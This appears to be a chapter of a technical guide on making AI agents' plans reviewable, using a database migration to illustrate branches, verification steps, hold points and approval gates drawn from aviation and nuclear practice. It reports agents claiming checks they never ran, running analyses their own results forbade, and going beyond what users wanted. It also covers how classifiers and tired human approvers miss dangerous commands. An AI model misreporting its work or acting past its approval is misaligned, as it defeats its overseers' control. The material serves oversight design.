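Shared exits sharply reduce the number of paths. Suppose that passing each of the ten tests leads to the next step, and failing any of them leads to the same stopping procedure. There are then only 11 paths, one that passes every test and ten that each fail at a different test. The reviewer can read the stopping procedure once but must check that it works from all ten points of failure.

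The stopping procedure should leave the system in a default safe state. Before the switch to the new database, that means the application is running normally on `customers_old` and the agent has stopped. After the switch, customers start saving changes in `customers_new`, and going back would lose them, so the plan needs a different safe state for each phase. Some work, such as landing an aircraft, has no safe stopping point partway through.

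Sometimes both sides of a branch must continue, as when an agent compresses a large backup but leaves a small one alone. The two paths can merge at a check confirming that everything the later steps rely on is the same either way. If a plan has ten branches and one such check after the fifth, the reviewer reads 32 paths before the check and 32 after it, or 64 in total. With a check after every branch, the reviewer reads only 20 short pieces. Merging the paths this way fails if the check misses a difference that matters later.

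Conditions on dangerous steps help most. If the deletion step requires a working backup and the executor enforces this, the requirement applies on all 1,024 paths. The reviewer can then rule out deletion without a backup by reading one step, and a program can trace the remaining paths.

### Text or flowchart

A flowchart shows branches directly. Usually, diamonds contain questions, rectangles contain actions, and lines show where to go next. Barnes and colleagues reviewed flowcharts from seven nuclear plant operators. They also interviewed designers and the examiners who license reactor operators.

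Barnes and colleagues expected flowcharts to reduce errors in procedures with many decisions, because the user answers one simple question at a time and needn't remember earlier answers. But they found so little research on flowchart procedures that they called their recommendations hypotheses. Their evidence came from other fields. In a 1975 study of telephone dialing instructions, Kammann found that people understood flowcharts better than ordinary prose. Aspinall found in 1976 that nurses diagnosed illnesses more accurately with decision trees. Neither result shows that a flowchart works better than a well-written list of IF and THEN steps.

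They also found a hazard in the flowchart format. One flowchart asked whether the reactor's cooling water was far enough below boiling, then whether the coolant pumps were available. If both answers were yes, the operator started the pumps. An operator who answered no to the first question moved on and never came back to it, so if the water later cooled enough, the flowchart would not lead the operator to start the pumps. A text step that lists both conditions together makes it clearer that both must be met, in either order.

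Flowcharts also have less room for detail and are clumsy for showing long runs of actions with few decisions. Plants with General Electric boiling water reactors used large charts with several procedures side by side, because operators had to carry out the procedures at the same time and kept losing their place in text versions. Even with these charts, an operator might have to follow up to eight paths at once.

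The Advanced Test Reactor team chose text in two columns, mainly because they thought operators would accept it more readily. The left column contains the instruction, and the right column, headed "Response not obtained", contains what to do if the instruction doesn't work. Ostrom and colleagues illustrate the format with a procedure for changing a light bulb. If the old bulb won't come out, the instruction in the right column is to buy a new lamp.

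This layout suits AI plans well because it places each failure response beside the action it belongs to, and the reviewer can see from an empty cell where the planner has not provided one. A program could draw a flowchart from the same text for a reviewer who wants to see the branches, so a company doesn't have to choose a single format.

### How language models handle conditions

A clear branch is useful only if the executor follows it correctly. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. No model met more than 42% of the conditional requirements, whereas the best model met 60% of those stated plainly.

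To find out why, they took conditional requirements that four of the models had failed and removed the conditions, so that the requirements always applied. If a model then succeeded, they counted the original failure as an error in checking the condition. These errors were more than 30% of the failures. The models are now old. The test also left out requirements whose conditions were false, so it could not count the times a model acted when it should have held back, which matters for safety.

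*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models for that kind of error. The agents analyzed industrial data in stages, and some analyses were valid only if an earlier check had passed. For example, measurements from an unreliable gauge should not go into later calculations. The tasks came in matched versions, with the same check passing in one and failing in another. The agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should not have.

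The agents often computed the correct result and then ran the analysis that this result ruled out (174 cases). Peng and colleagues counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent left it out of its final report. In a separate review of 11 of the agents, experts estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases. Agents might also take more care over deleting a database, which is much more serious than an unnecessary calculation.

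The standard instructions didn't say that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. Adding this statement raised the top-ranked agent's accuracy on decisions not to continue from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% on decisions not to continue. A plan should therefore say that stopping for a good reason counts as finishing, but a company can't rely on that wording alone.

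Models have more trouble with nested conditions. *IFHierBench* (2026) tested seven leading models on 600 prompts with requirements at different depths. The models did well on flat lists, but their accuracy fell sharply as the nesting deepened, and the strongest scored just above 50%. The order of branches can also matter. In the video tasks of *Video-IFBench* (2026), most models favored the first of several branches and did worse when the correct one came later.

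Larger models can handle deeper branching better, but not always consistently. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026) tested whether models could turn a branching medical specification into working code. A small model solved 38% of the simplest tasks and none of the most complex. A larger one averaged 78% on the simplest and 79% on the most complex, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell from 69% to 47%, which is poor for a procedure that has to work every time.

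Planners can also leave conditions out. *SMH-Bench* (2026) had agents set up automatic actions in simulated smart homes. In the interactive tasks, missing conditions accounted for 22% of GPT-5.4's errors and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These shares don't show how often either model failed.

Experiments in *Test, then Route* (2026) suggest that models judge a condition and choose the matching action in separate stages. A plan can separate them too. Ordinary code can count the rows and record whether the numbers match, so the model doesn't have to judge the condition. The database's access controls can then block deletion until the record shows a match, even if the agent ignores the result.

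### A branch for the record count

Line 3 of the original plan was "Make sure the data looks good". The table replaces it with two counts and a shared exit, in the two-column format of the Advanced Test Reactor's procedures. The step numbers and times are invented.

| Step | Instruction | Response not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Count the rows in the customer table of `customers_old`. Expected: 2,013,406. | IF the count differs OR no count arrives within 5 minutes, THEN GO TO step 20. |
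| 9 | Count the rows in the customer table of `customers_new`. Expected: 2,013,406. | IF the count differs OR no count arrives within 5 minutes, THEN GO TO step 20. |
| 10 | Switch the application to `customers_new`. | GO TO step 30, the exit for a failed switch. |
| 20 | Turn off the application's read-only mode, leaving it on `customers_old`. | Call the on-call engineer, then GO TO step 21. |
| 21 | Send the counts and the copying log to the database owner. | Call the on-call engineer, then GO TO step 22. |
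| 22 | End the run without changing or deleting either database. | Call the on-call engineer. |

The branch applies if a count is wrong or never arrives. The condition "IF the counts differ" would have missed a count that never arrives. Step 8 also checks the old database's row count against the number recorded before the copy, because a program that added rows to both databases could make their totals agree.

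Once step 20 lets customers make changes again, the copy is out of date, so the agent must start a new run instead of returning to step 9. If the plan retried automatically by emptying `customers_new` and copying everything again, an agent that emptied the wrong database would destroy the original records. Copying into a third, empty database would avoid that hazard.

The branch tests only the number of rows. If all 2,013,406 customer records arrived with the wrong address, both counts would still be correct and the agent would go on to step 10.

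## Verification steps and independent checks

A verification step confirms by observation that an earlier action had its intended effect. The row counts are one example, but they can't catch wrong addresses, so the plan also needs a check that can. Airlines have used verification steps in their checklists for decades and have found that people can complete one without checking anything.

### Do-lists and challenge-response

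Airlines run checklists in two main ways. With a do-list, one pilot reads each item in turn, and the other sets the control and announces its new position. With challenge-response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. Then one reads each item (the challenge), both look at the control, and the other states its position (the response). The Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) calls challenge-response a "verification list".

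Degani and Wiener identify two kinds of redundancy in the challenge-response method. In set-up redundancy, the crew does the work from memory and then confirms it from the list, so a missed item goes uncaught only if they miss it again during the check. In mutual redundancy, two pilots watch each other, so a mistake goes uncaught only if both miss it.

A do-list provides no redundancy in setting up the aircraft, because the crew deals with each item only once. If the pilots are interrupted and resume one line too far down, they have no later check to catch the skipped item.

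When an airline assigns a checklist to one pilot, it loses the mutual redundancy of two pilots checking each other. Republic Airlines did this with the climb checklist on its MD-82s. On a flight in 1983, the first officer was working through that checklist alone when the captain called for the flaps and slats to be retracted, and then a controller called on the radio. The first officer later thought the center tank's fuel pumps might have stayed off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah, with the wing tanks empty and enough fuel in the center tank to finish the flight. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet.

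An AI agent that follows its plan works from a do-list. It has set-up redundancy only if the plan contains separate verification steps, and mutual redundancy only if something other than the agent carries out those steps.

### What pilots did in the cockpit

The 42 crews that Degani and Wiener observed all flew Boeing 737s and 757s for one US airline. The researchers decided against a statistical analysis of the accident and incident reports they had collected, because most accident reports described the outcome but not the checklist error behind it. One database, run by NASA, held voluntary reports, which can be a biased sample. The study therefore identifies ways checks fail but not how often each failure happens.

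Some pilots ran the checklist from memory. At night they took out the card but left the light off, so they couldn't have read it. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot.

Pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard the challenge, without looking at the control, especially during a busy approach to landing. This removed the set-up redundancy. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, which removed the mutual redundancy as well. Several crews called out and answered items in groups. When a list was long, crews tended to skip the set-up from memory and use the list as a do-list.

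A paper card also doesn't show how far the crew has got. Some airlines print "checklist complete" as the last item. When the card left it out, pilots often skipped or mumbled the call. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that people omit 1% of items when they can't tick them off, and 0.3% when they can. For a list of 20 items, the chance of at least one omission would fall from 18% to 6%. Software that runs an agent can tick off each step automatically.

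Even looking at a control does not always catch an error. Many of the pilots the researchers interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it as correct because they expected it to be. In the Dallas crash of 1988, the cockpit recorder picked up the challenge "flaps" and the reply "fifteen, fifteen, green light", although the flaps were retracted. The reply came in less than a second, which left little time to look.

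A later study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), reports on 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, rode along and noted every departure from written procedure that he could see. The table sorts the 194 departures that involved checklists, and its right-hand column lists similar mistakes an AI agent might make.

| What pilots did | Times | A similar mistake by an AI agent |
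|---|---|---|
| Used a challenge-response list as a do-list | 48 | Treats doing the action as proof that it worked |
| Answered without looking, or gave the wrong status | 43 | Reports a pass without reading the result |
| Left out an item or completed only part of it | 42 | Compares names but not addresses |
| Ran the list at a bad time | 31 | Counts the rows while the copy is still running |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | Works from an earlier version of the plan |
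| Did not call for the list | 13 | Switches the application over before any check |

These lapses probably occurred in well under 1% of the opportunities for them, but crews corrected only 28 of the 194. First officers corrected 12% of the deviations captains made while flying, whereas captains corrected 28% of those first officers made. Dismukes and Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak up. The counts are rough because one person made all the observations and judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads.

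### How long a checklist should be

One airline's checklists for the DC-9 had 81 items between engine start and takeoff. Those who favor long lists argue that a list used to verify the aircraft's set-up should include everything the crew set up. Others prefer short lists because they think pilots hurry through long ones or skip them, but nobody will notice a mistake in an item that isn't on the list. Airlines disagreed even about listing shoulder harnesses, which some considered critical and others thought pilots would fasten without a reminder.

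Boeing's rule for the 757 was to keep checklists short by including only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation and leaving out anything that the aircraft's computer monitored and announced. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recommended almost the same rule. Some airlines objected that computers fail too, and kept the monitored items. Degani and Wiener found that one airline's 757 crews checked 13 items before takeoff and another's checked 50.

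The objectors could point to Detroit and Dallas, where the takeoff warning had failed. Dismukes and Berman (2008) note in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* that the warning also failed in Madrid in August 2008. An MD-82 attempted to take off without its flaps set, and the warning did not sound.

Electronic checklists are a compromise in which the item stays on the list but a computer helps check it. On the Boeing 777, many items turn green only when sensors confirm that the control is in the right position. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes how two Boeing employees reviewed 81 accidents and estimated the probability that such a list would have prevented each one. The probabilities added up to about 15 accidents prevented, compared with 8 for a simpler electronic list without sensors or links to the aircraft's alerts. Boorman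 acknowledges that the two employees were not unbiased.

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, report evidence of a possible drawback to having the computer do all the checking. They had 12 airline crews fly a simulator with a paper list, an electronic list on which the crews acknowledged each item, or an electronic list that marked items complete automatically. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated an engine shutdown and raised a related concern, that crews may come to rely on what the checklist shows about the state of the aircraft.

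Boeing's rule is a sensible starting point for AI plans, because every line takes a reviewer time to read. If the new database already rejects duplicate customer numbers, the plan doesn't need a separate step to find them. But the airlines' objection still applies. At Detroit, the warning system had no power, so it stayed silent, just as it would have if nothing had been wrong. An automatic check should therefore report each pass with the time and the value it found, and the executor should treat a missing report as a failure.

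### When a second check adds little

If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, the second will miss a tenth of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of all errors.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and the second copies the first one's answer half the time. When the first misses an error, the second always misses it if it copies and has a 10% chance of missing it otherwise. Its chance of missing that error is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.10), or 55%, so the two checks together miss 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5%, of errors. In general, if each check misses a share *m* of errors and the second copies the first a share *c* of the time, together they miss *m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*].

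The independent second check cut misses by 9 percentage points, from 10% to 1%. If the second checker copies the first checker's answer half the time, that benefit halves to 4.5 points, and if it always copies, there is no benefit.

Nuclear risk analysts make a similar adjustment. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park) describes a method with five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete. The method's equation for high dependence is (1 + *m*) / 2, which also gives 55% when *m* is 10%.

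Checkers can make the same mistake without copying each other. Two runs of one language model may misread a line of a plan in the same way. Two different methods of counting records will both give the wrong answer if the agent runs them on the wrong server. A second check is more useful if it uses different information, such as the contents of the records instead of their number, or reaches the database through a different connection.

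More checks also produce more false alarms. If two independent checks each stop 10% of harmless plans, and either one can stop a plan, together they stop 19%.

### What a verification step needs

Line 5 of the original plan was "Test everything and fix any issues", which gives neither the agent nor the reviewer anything to look for. A verification step needs something to observe, its expected value, and a checker that doesn't rely on the planner's word.

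Degani and Wiener advise pilots to answer a challenge with the value they see instead of "checked" or "set". A pilot who wrote to the NASA database suggested the same thing, giving "Altimeters—30.10" as an example. The pilot argued that stating the value takes no longer and that "checked" is too easy to say without looking.

Answering with values helps, but the Dallas crew did that and could still recite "fifteen, fifteen, green light" because it was the usual answer. An agent can recite an expected value even more easily, since its plan contains the expected count of 2,013,406, and agents sometimes report checks they never ran. The observed value should therefore come from a record the agent can't write to, such as the database's log or the output of a separate program.

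The expected value also needs an independent source. In the database plan, the expected count is taken from `customers_old` before the copy begins. If the agent could fill in the expected value after seeing the result, it could make any result pass.

After the switch to the new database, the agent may report that its command succeeded, but that only means the system accepted the command. A better check is to have the company's monitoring system count the application's open connections to `customers_old` five minutes after the switch. The count should be zero.

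### Checks before a command runs

A verification step normally comes after an action, which is too late if the action is a deletion. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested checks that run just before an agent's command or edit takes effect. The checks are ordinary programs, so the same input always gives the same result. They are meant mainly to prevent silent failures, in which an action does the wrong thing without an error message.

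The first experiment used 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A fifth were valid. The rest were split equally among four faults: a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long-form option, and an invalid short-form option. The checker tested the syntax, looked for the program, and compared the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It typically took under 3 milliseconds per command.

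The checks for syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms and caught every command with those faults, which by design made up half of the invalid commands in the test. Every false alarm came from a real option that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Letting the checker pass one ambiguous type of option cut the false alarms to 7.0%, and no more errors were missed. However, none of the planted errors was of that type, so the change might let more errors through in practice.

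In the second experiment, Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 files of Python code to compare ways of specifying where a change goes. Edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files when the code had shifted by one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, because some functions shared a name. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never silently changed the wrong place. If the text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

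Althoubi also built a guard that refuses an edit unless its target is clear. It let through one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a method that accepted approximate matches.

An instruction to delete "the second database on the server", like a line number, may point to the wrong item if the order changes. A name is better but can still be ambiguous if a test server and the live server each have a `customers_old`. Before deleting anything, a guard should check the name, the server and an internal identifier against the values the plan recorded at the start, and refuse if any differs.

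Althoubi created the errors artificially and tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid, so it is unknown what share of real agents' errors the checks would catch. The checks also test only whether an action can run as written, so a correctly typed command to delete the only good copy of the customer records would pass.

### Comparing every record

In this invented example, the plan needs a new step, 9A, that compares the records themselves to catch wrong addresses. The step goes between the second row count and the switch, while the application is still in read-only mode.

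| Part | Step 9A |
|---|---|
| Action | Compare every field of every customer record in `customers_old` with the same field in `customers_new`. |
| What to observe | The number of records that match, the number that differ, and the number found in only one database. |
| Expected values | 2,013,406 match, 0 differ, 0 in only one database. |
| Checker | The database team's comparison program, with its own read-only login. The agent can start the program but can't change it or its report. |
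| Response not obtained | IF any number is not as expected OR no report arrives within 30 minutes, THEN GO TO step 20. |

Step 20 is the existing exit that keeps the application on the old database, so the reviewer has no new failure path to study.

A planner might propose checking a sample instead, like the careless agent that checked only ten rows. If 1% of the addresses were wrong, affecting about 20,000 customers, ten random rows would include no wrong addresses 90% of the time. A sample of 299 rows would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only 20 addresses were wrong, a sample of that size would include one about 0.3% of the time. Sampling makes sense when a person has to read the records, but a program can compare all of them.

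The comparison may be less independent than it looks. Suppose the new database stores phone numbers in a different format. A direct comparison would then flag all two million records as different, so the comparison program has to convert the old numbers first. If it uses the agent's conversion code, and that code drops the last digit of foreign numbers, those numbers will be missing the same digit on both sides, and every record will still match. The database team should write its own conversion from the description of the two formats, without looking at the agent's code.

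## Hold points and human approval

In procedure writing, a hold point is a point past which work may not continue until a named person or body has checked the work and released it. For example, a comparison program can establish that an old and a new database contain the same records, but someone who knows what else depends on the old one has to decide whether the company can do without it. The agent must wait while that person checks.

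### What a hold point requires

The Department of Energy's 1992 guide has several ways to mark progress through a procedure, and a hold point is the strictest.

| Mark | Who makes it | What it records | Does work stop for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-off box | The worker | The worker has done the step. | No |
| Sign-off | The worker | A named person vouches that the step succeeded. | No |
| Independent verification | Someone who did not do the step | A second person has confirmed the result. | Only if the procedure requires it |
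| Hold point | A named inspector or approver | The inspector has examined the result and released the next step. | Yes |

In the department's example, a worker tightens bolts with a wrench set to 90 foot-pounds. The words "Hold Point" appear above the step, and below it is a blank line with the title "QA Inspector" (quality assurance) underneath. A line without a title is for the worker's own initials, so a reader can see who has to sign. Two actions that each need a signature must be separate steps.

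The guide's sample procedure applies the same idea to a package of used parts that may be radioactive. A worker seals the parts in a can and bags the can. A health physicist, a specialist in radiation protection, measures the contamination and the gas escaping from the package, compares both with stated limits, and initials and dates the bag's label. If either reading exceeds its limit, the worker stops and contacts the supervisor. The worker may move the can to another room only after the physicist clears it.

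Some hold points have legal force. According to the NRC, US rules on storing spent nuclear fuel require inspectors who did not do the work. FindLaw's copy of the same rule, *Licensee and certificate holder inspection*, adds that work should not continue past a mandatory hold point without the consent of a designated representative. The company must mark these hold points in its documents.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses hold points for whole stages of a project. ONR's *Commencement of Construction of the Pumping Station at Hinkley Point C* records that the power station's builder needed ONR's agreement before it could start on the first reactor's pumping station. The license condition behind this hold point requires documents that justify the safety of the work, so ONR does not have to gather the evidence itself. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* calls for control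 in proportion to the hazard.

Under rules like these, an agent could not release its own hold point. A second copy of the same model would not be independent enough to release it either.

### Two hold points that failed

Jefferson Lab's *Understanding the Importance of Hold Points* (2015) describes two failures at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In the first, a technician found contamination in a fume hood above the level that triggered a hold point. The technician, the person responsible for the work and the program manager discussed the risk of leaving it there over the weekend, and staff then applied a decontamination gel. Nobody asked whether the work documents allowed this. The gel may have spread the contamination to the floor and out of the laboratory, and the corrective actions disrupted operations for weeks. The staff had assumed that a discussion with the right people released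 the hold point if nobody objected.

The second failure happened during work on a light inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material. The work permit set contamination levels at which the team had to stop and call the health physicist. The team went over these levels at a briefing and started work within an hour or so. A reading then exceeded one of the levels, but nobody remembered the number, and they finished the job.

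Software can easily prevent the second kind of failure by comparing each reading with the limit. The first kind is harder to prevent because it depends on what counts as approval. If a manager writes "looks good, thanks" in a chat about the database migration, an agent might take that as permission to delete the old database.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an auto mode in which a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test by the company's staff, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as consent to that particular action. For example,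 one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change was not permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

A release should name the exact action it permits. Jefferson Lab advises deciding before work starts what counts as approval, how workers will learn of any limits on it, and what conditions must be met before anyone releases the hold. If these are unclear when a hold point takes effect, work should stay stopped until someone settles them.

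### What people do with approval prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. People who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most single commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. But 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

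To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

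| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A rule that stopped any command flagged by either the tester or the classifier would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than six. This seems to be another case of dependent checks, with both overlooking some of the same commands.

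The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, it found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

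Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people think more about a plan than about a single command. It does not show that they find hazards, because Anthropic does not give the reasons for the rejections. A user might reject a plan because it is too ambitious, uses the wrong tool or misunderstands the request. Measuring how many errors people find in a plan they read takes separate experiments.

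### Where to put the stops

Hold points belong before actions that can't be undone. Training slides from Chelan PUD, a public utility in Washington State, define a critical step as one that will cause "immediate, irreversible, and/or intolerable harm" if done improperly. Their examples include energizing a power line and clicking "Send" on an email.

In the database plan, deletion is clearly a critical step. The agent can discard a bad copy and start again, so copying records into an empty database is not critical. The switch to the new database falls between the two because it gets harder to reverse as customers save new changes. A bank might want a hold point there too, but for most companies, the full comparison of records before the switch and the exit for a failed switch are probably enough.

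A hold point should also come as late as possible before the irreversible step, when the approver can see the most evidence. Someone who approves the whole plan at the start sees only what the planner expects to happen. Just before the deletion, the same person can see the results of the comparison, a week of normal operation and a successful test of the backup.

A stop is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is more than the cost of the review, where *p* is the chance that something is wrong, *r* is the share of such problems the approver catches, and *L* is the loss that catching one prevents. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that deleting the old database would cost the company $2 million. An approver who catches 17% of problems saves an average of $340 per deletion, which more than pays for half an hour of work at $75. At the same odds, checking a file name that would take $20 of work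 to correct saves about a third of a cent, far less than the review costs.

The calculation also shows why hold points should be few. If the agent has already asked for approval of 50 harmless commands and *r* has fallen to 5%, the review before the deletion saves only $100 on average. The earlier prompts took up review time and removed most of the value of reviewing the deletion.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. An approver also needs time to look and a clear view of what is about to happen.

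### A model of when users should check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the placement of checks as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents on five tasks each. The agents mostly worked to the end without asking for confirmation, which seven of the eight people disliked. When a result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

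The model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If each step has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance that all the steps in between are right is *p*^(*j* − *i*). The chance that the first error is at step *m* is *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*). The expected time from step *i* is then

```
T(i, j) = C + P(all right) × R(j)
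            + Σ P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + F + E × (j − m + 1) + R(m − 1)]
```

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time the user needs to confirm the result, *D* the time to inspect one step, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *E* the time the agent takes to redo one step. *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time remaining after the user confirms step *k*. A program works backward from the last step to find the set of checks with the shortest total expected time. In the full model, the probabilities and times can differ from step to step.

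Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The chance of an error-free run in the table follows from the other figures. For shopping, it is 0.875^8, or 34%.

| Task | Steps | Chance that each step is right | Chance of an error-free run | Time saved by the model's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
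| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Cooking video game | 16 | 93% | 31% | 15.6% |

Across all three, the average time fell by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all the benefit came from errors near the beginning, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% when the error was in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

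The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of being right. At 99%, it placed only one check, at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the others, the checks clustered there. The positions mattered less than the number, since placing about as many checks at random took only slightly longer on average.

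For the database plan, a single check at the end would come after the deletion. The model fails here because it only covers errors that the agent can fix by redoing the work, and extra time can't restore a database that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues mention that their model leaves out the harm of permanent deletion, and they suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the model, the user also always recognizes an error at a check, but in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, people failed to identify an error.

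A company could still use the model to schedule optional checks on work the agent can redo, such as drafting the code that converts phone numbers. Hold points should depend on what the company could lose, even when the agent is almost always right.

### Tying the approval to the action

A hold point in a written plan does not stop an agent that can run the deletion command anyway. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems keep approvals separate from the actions they approve, as a click in an interface or a line in a log. A log entry showing that a reviewer approved a command doesn't identify which version she saw or what evidence she had. The agent also often has the password or access key for the action, so it can proceed without her approval.

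In their design, only a small separate program, the commit adapter, has the access key. When a person approves an action, the system adds a record to a ledger whose existing entries nobody can change. The record contains the evidence the approver saw, the approver's identity and authority, the time, and the version of the company's rules then in force. The adapter runs the action only if four conditions hold:

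1. The steps the agent actually took include the approval that this route through the plan requires.
2. The approver decided under the same version of the rules, and with the same earlier ledger entries in view, as the system fixed at the start of the run.
3. The item the adapter is about to act on is identical to the one the approver accepted. The adapter compares digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the item.
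4. Any reuse of an earlier approval, or any automatic rule that replaces one, has passed its own checks.

If the agent changed `customers_old` to `customers` in the deletion command after the owner approved it, the fingerprints would differ and the adapter would refuse to run it. But a fingerprint of the command doesn't show whether the database has changed since the approval. The plan should therefore give each release an expiry time and have the adapter test the preconditions again just before it acts.

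Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the checker that determines whether a plan contains the approvals it needs. It correctly classified all 999 artificial plans, some of which were complete while others had an approval that was missing, of the wrong kind or absent from some branches. They also reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions to see what would happen if the system sometimes skipped human approval.

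One rule let short translations skip review if they came from a low-risk subject area and passed automatic checks. In about 63% of the additional cases it let through, people had originally made a different decision, typically by editing the text. Some of those edits were only stylistic, but the result is a reason to be careful with standing exemptions such as "deletions of test databases need no approval".

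Nobody has yet compared the design with a working approval system. The design also protects nothing if the agent can find another copy of the access key. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, a valid record doesn't show that the approver was right, and the ledger would record careless approvals too.

### A hold point before the deletion

The database plan needs one hold point, which becomes step 14, with the deletion as step 15. The numbers and details here are invented.

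> **HOLD POINT: Database owner**
>
> **14.** Send the release request to the database owner.
>
> IF the owner refuses OR 48 hours pass without an answer, THEN leave `customers_old` in place and end the run.
>
> Released by: ____________ Database owner. Date and time: ____________

No reply counts as a refusal, because keeping the old database for another week only takes up storage. A release expires after one hour. The agent's own login can't delete databases, and the program that can delete them won't run step 15 without a matching release.

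The owner should see the evidence instead of the agent's argument for going ahead. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier was worse at catching actions that went too far when it was shown both those messages and the output of the agent's tools. That result concerns a model, but a confident summary could plausibly mislead a busy person too. Each line of the release request therefore comes from a system the agent can't alter.

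| What the owner must see | Release request for step 15 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Delete the database `customers_old` on server db-03. The full command appears underneath. | Deletion program |
| What the company would lose | Deletion is permanent. Backup B-17 would be the only remaining copy of the original database. | Approved plan |
| Whether the copy was complete | 2,013,406 records matched, 0 differed, and 0 were in only one database. | Comparison program |
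| Whether the new database works | The application has used only `customers_new` for 7 days and 3 hours. | Monitoring system |
| Whether the company could recover | A test restore of B-17 succeeded 5 hours ago. | Backup system |
| What else uses the old database | `billing_batch` connected on each of the past 7 nights, most recently at 02:10. | Database connection log |
| Departures from the plan | None. | Execution log |

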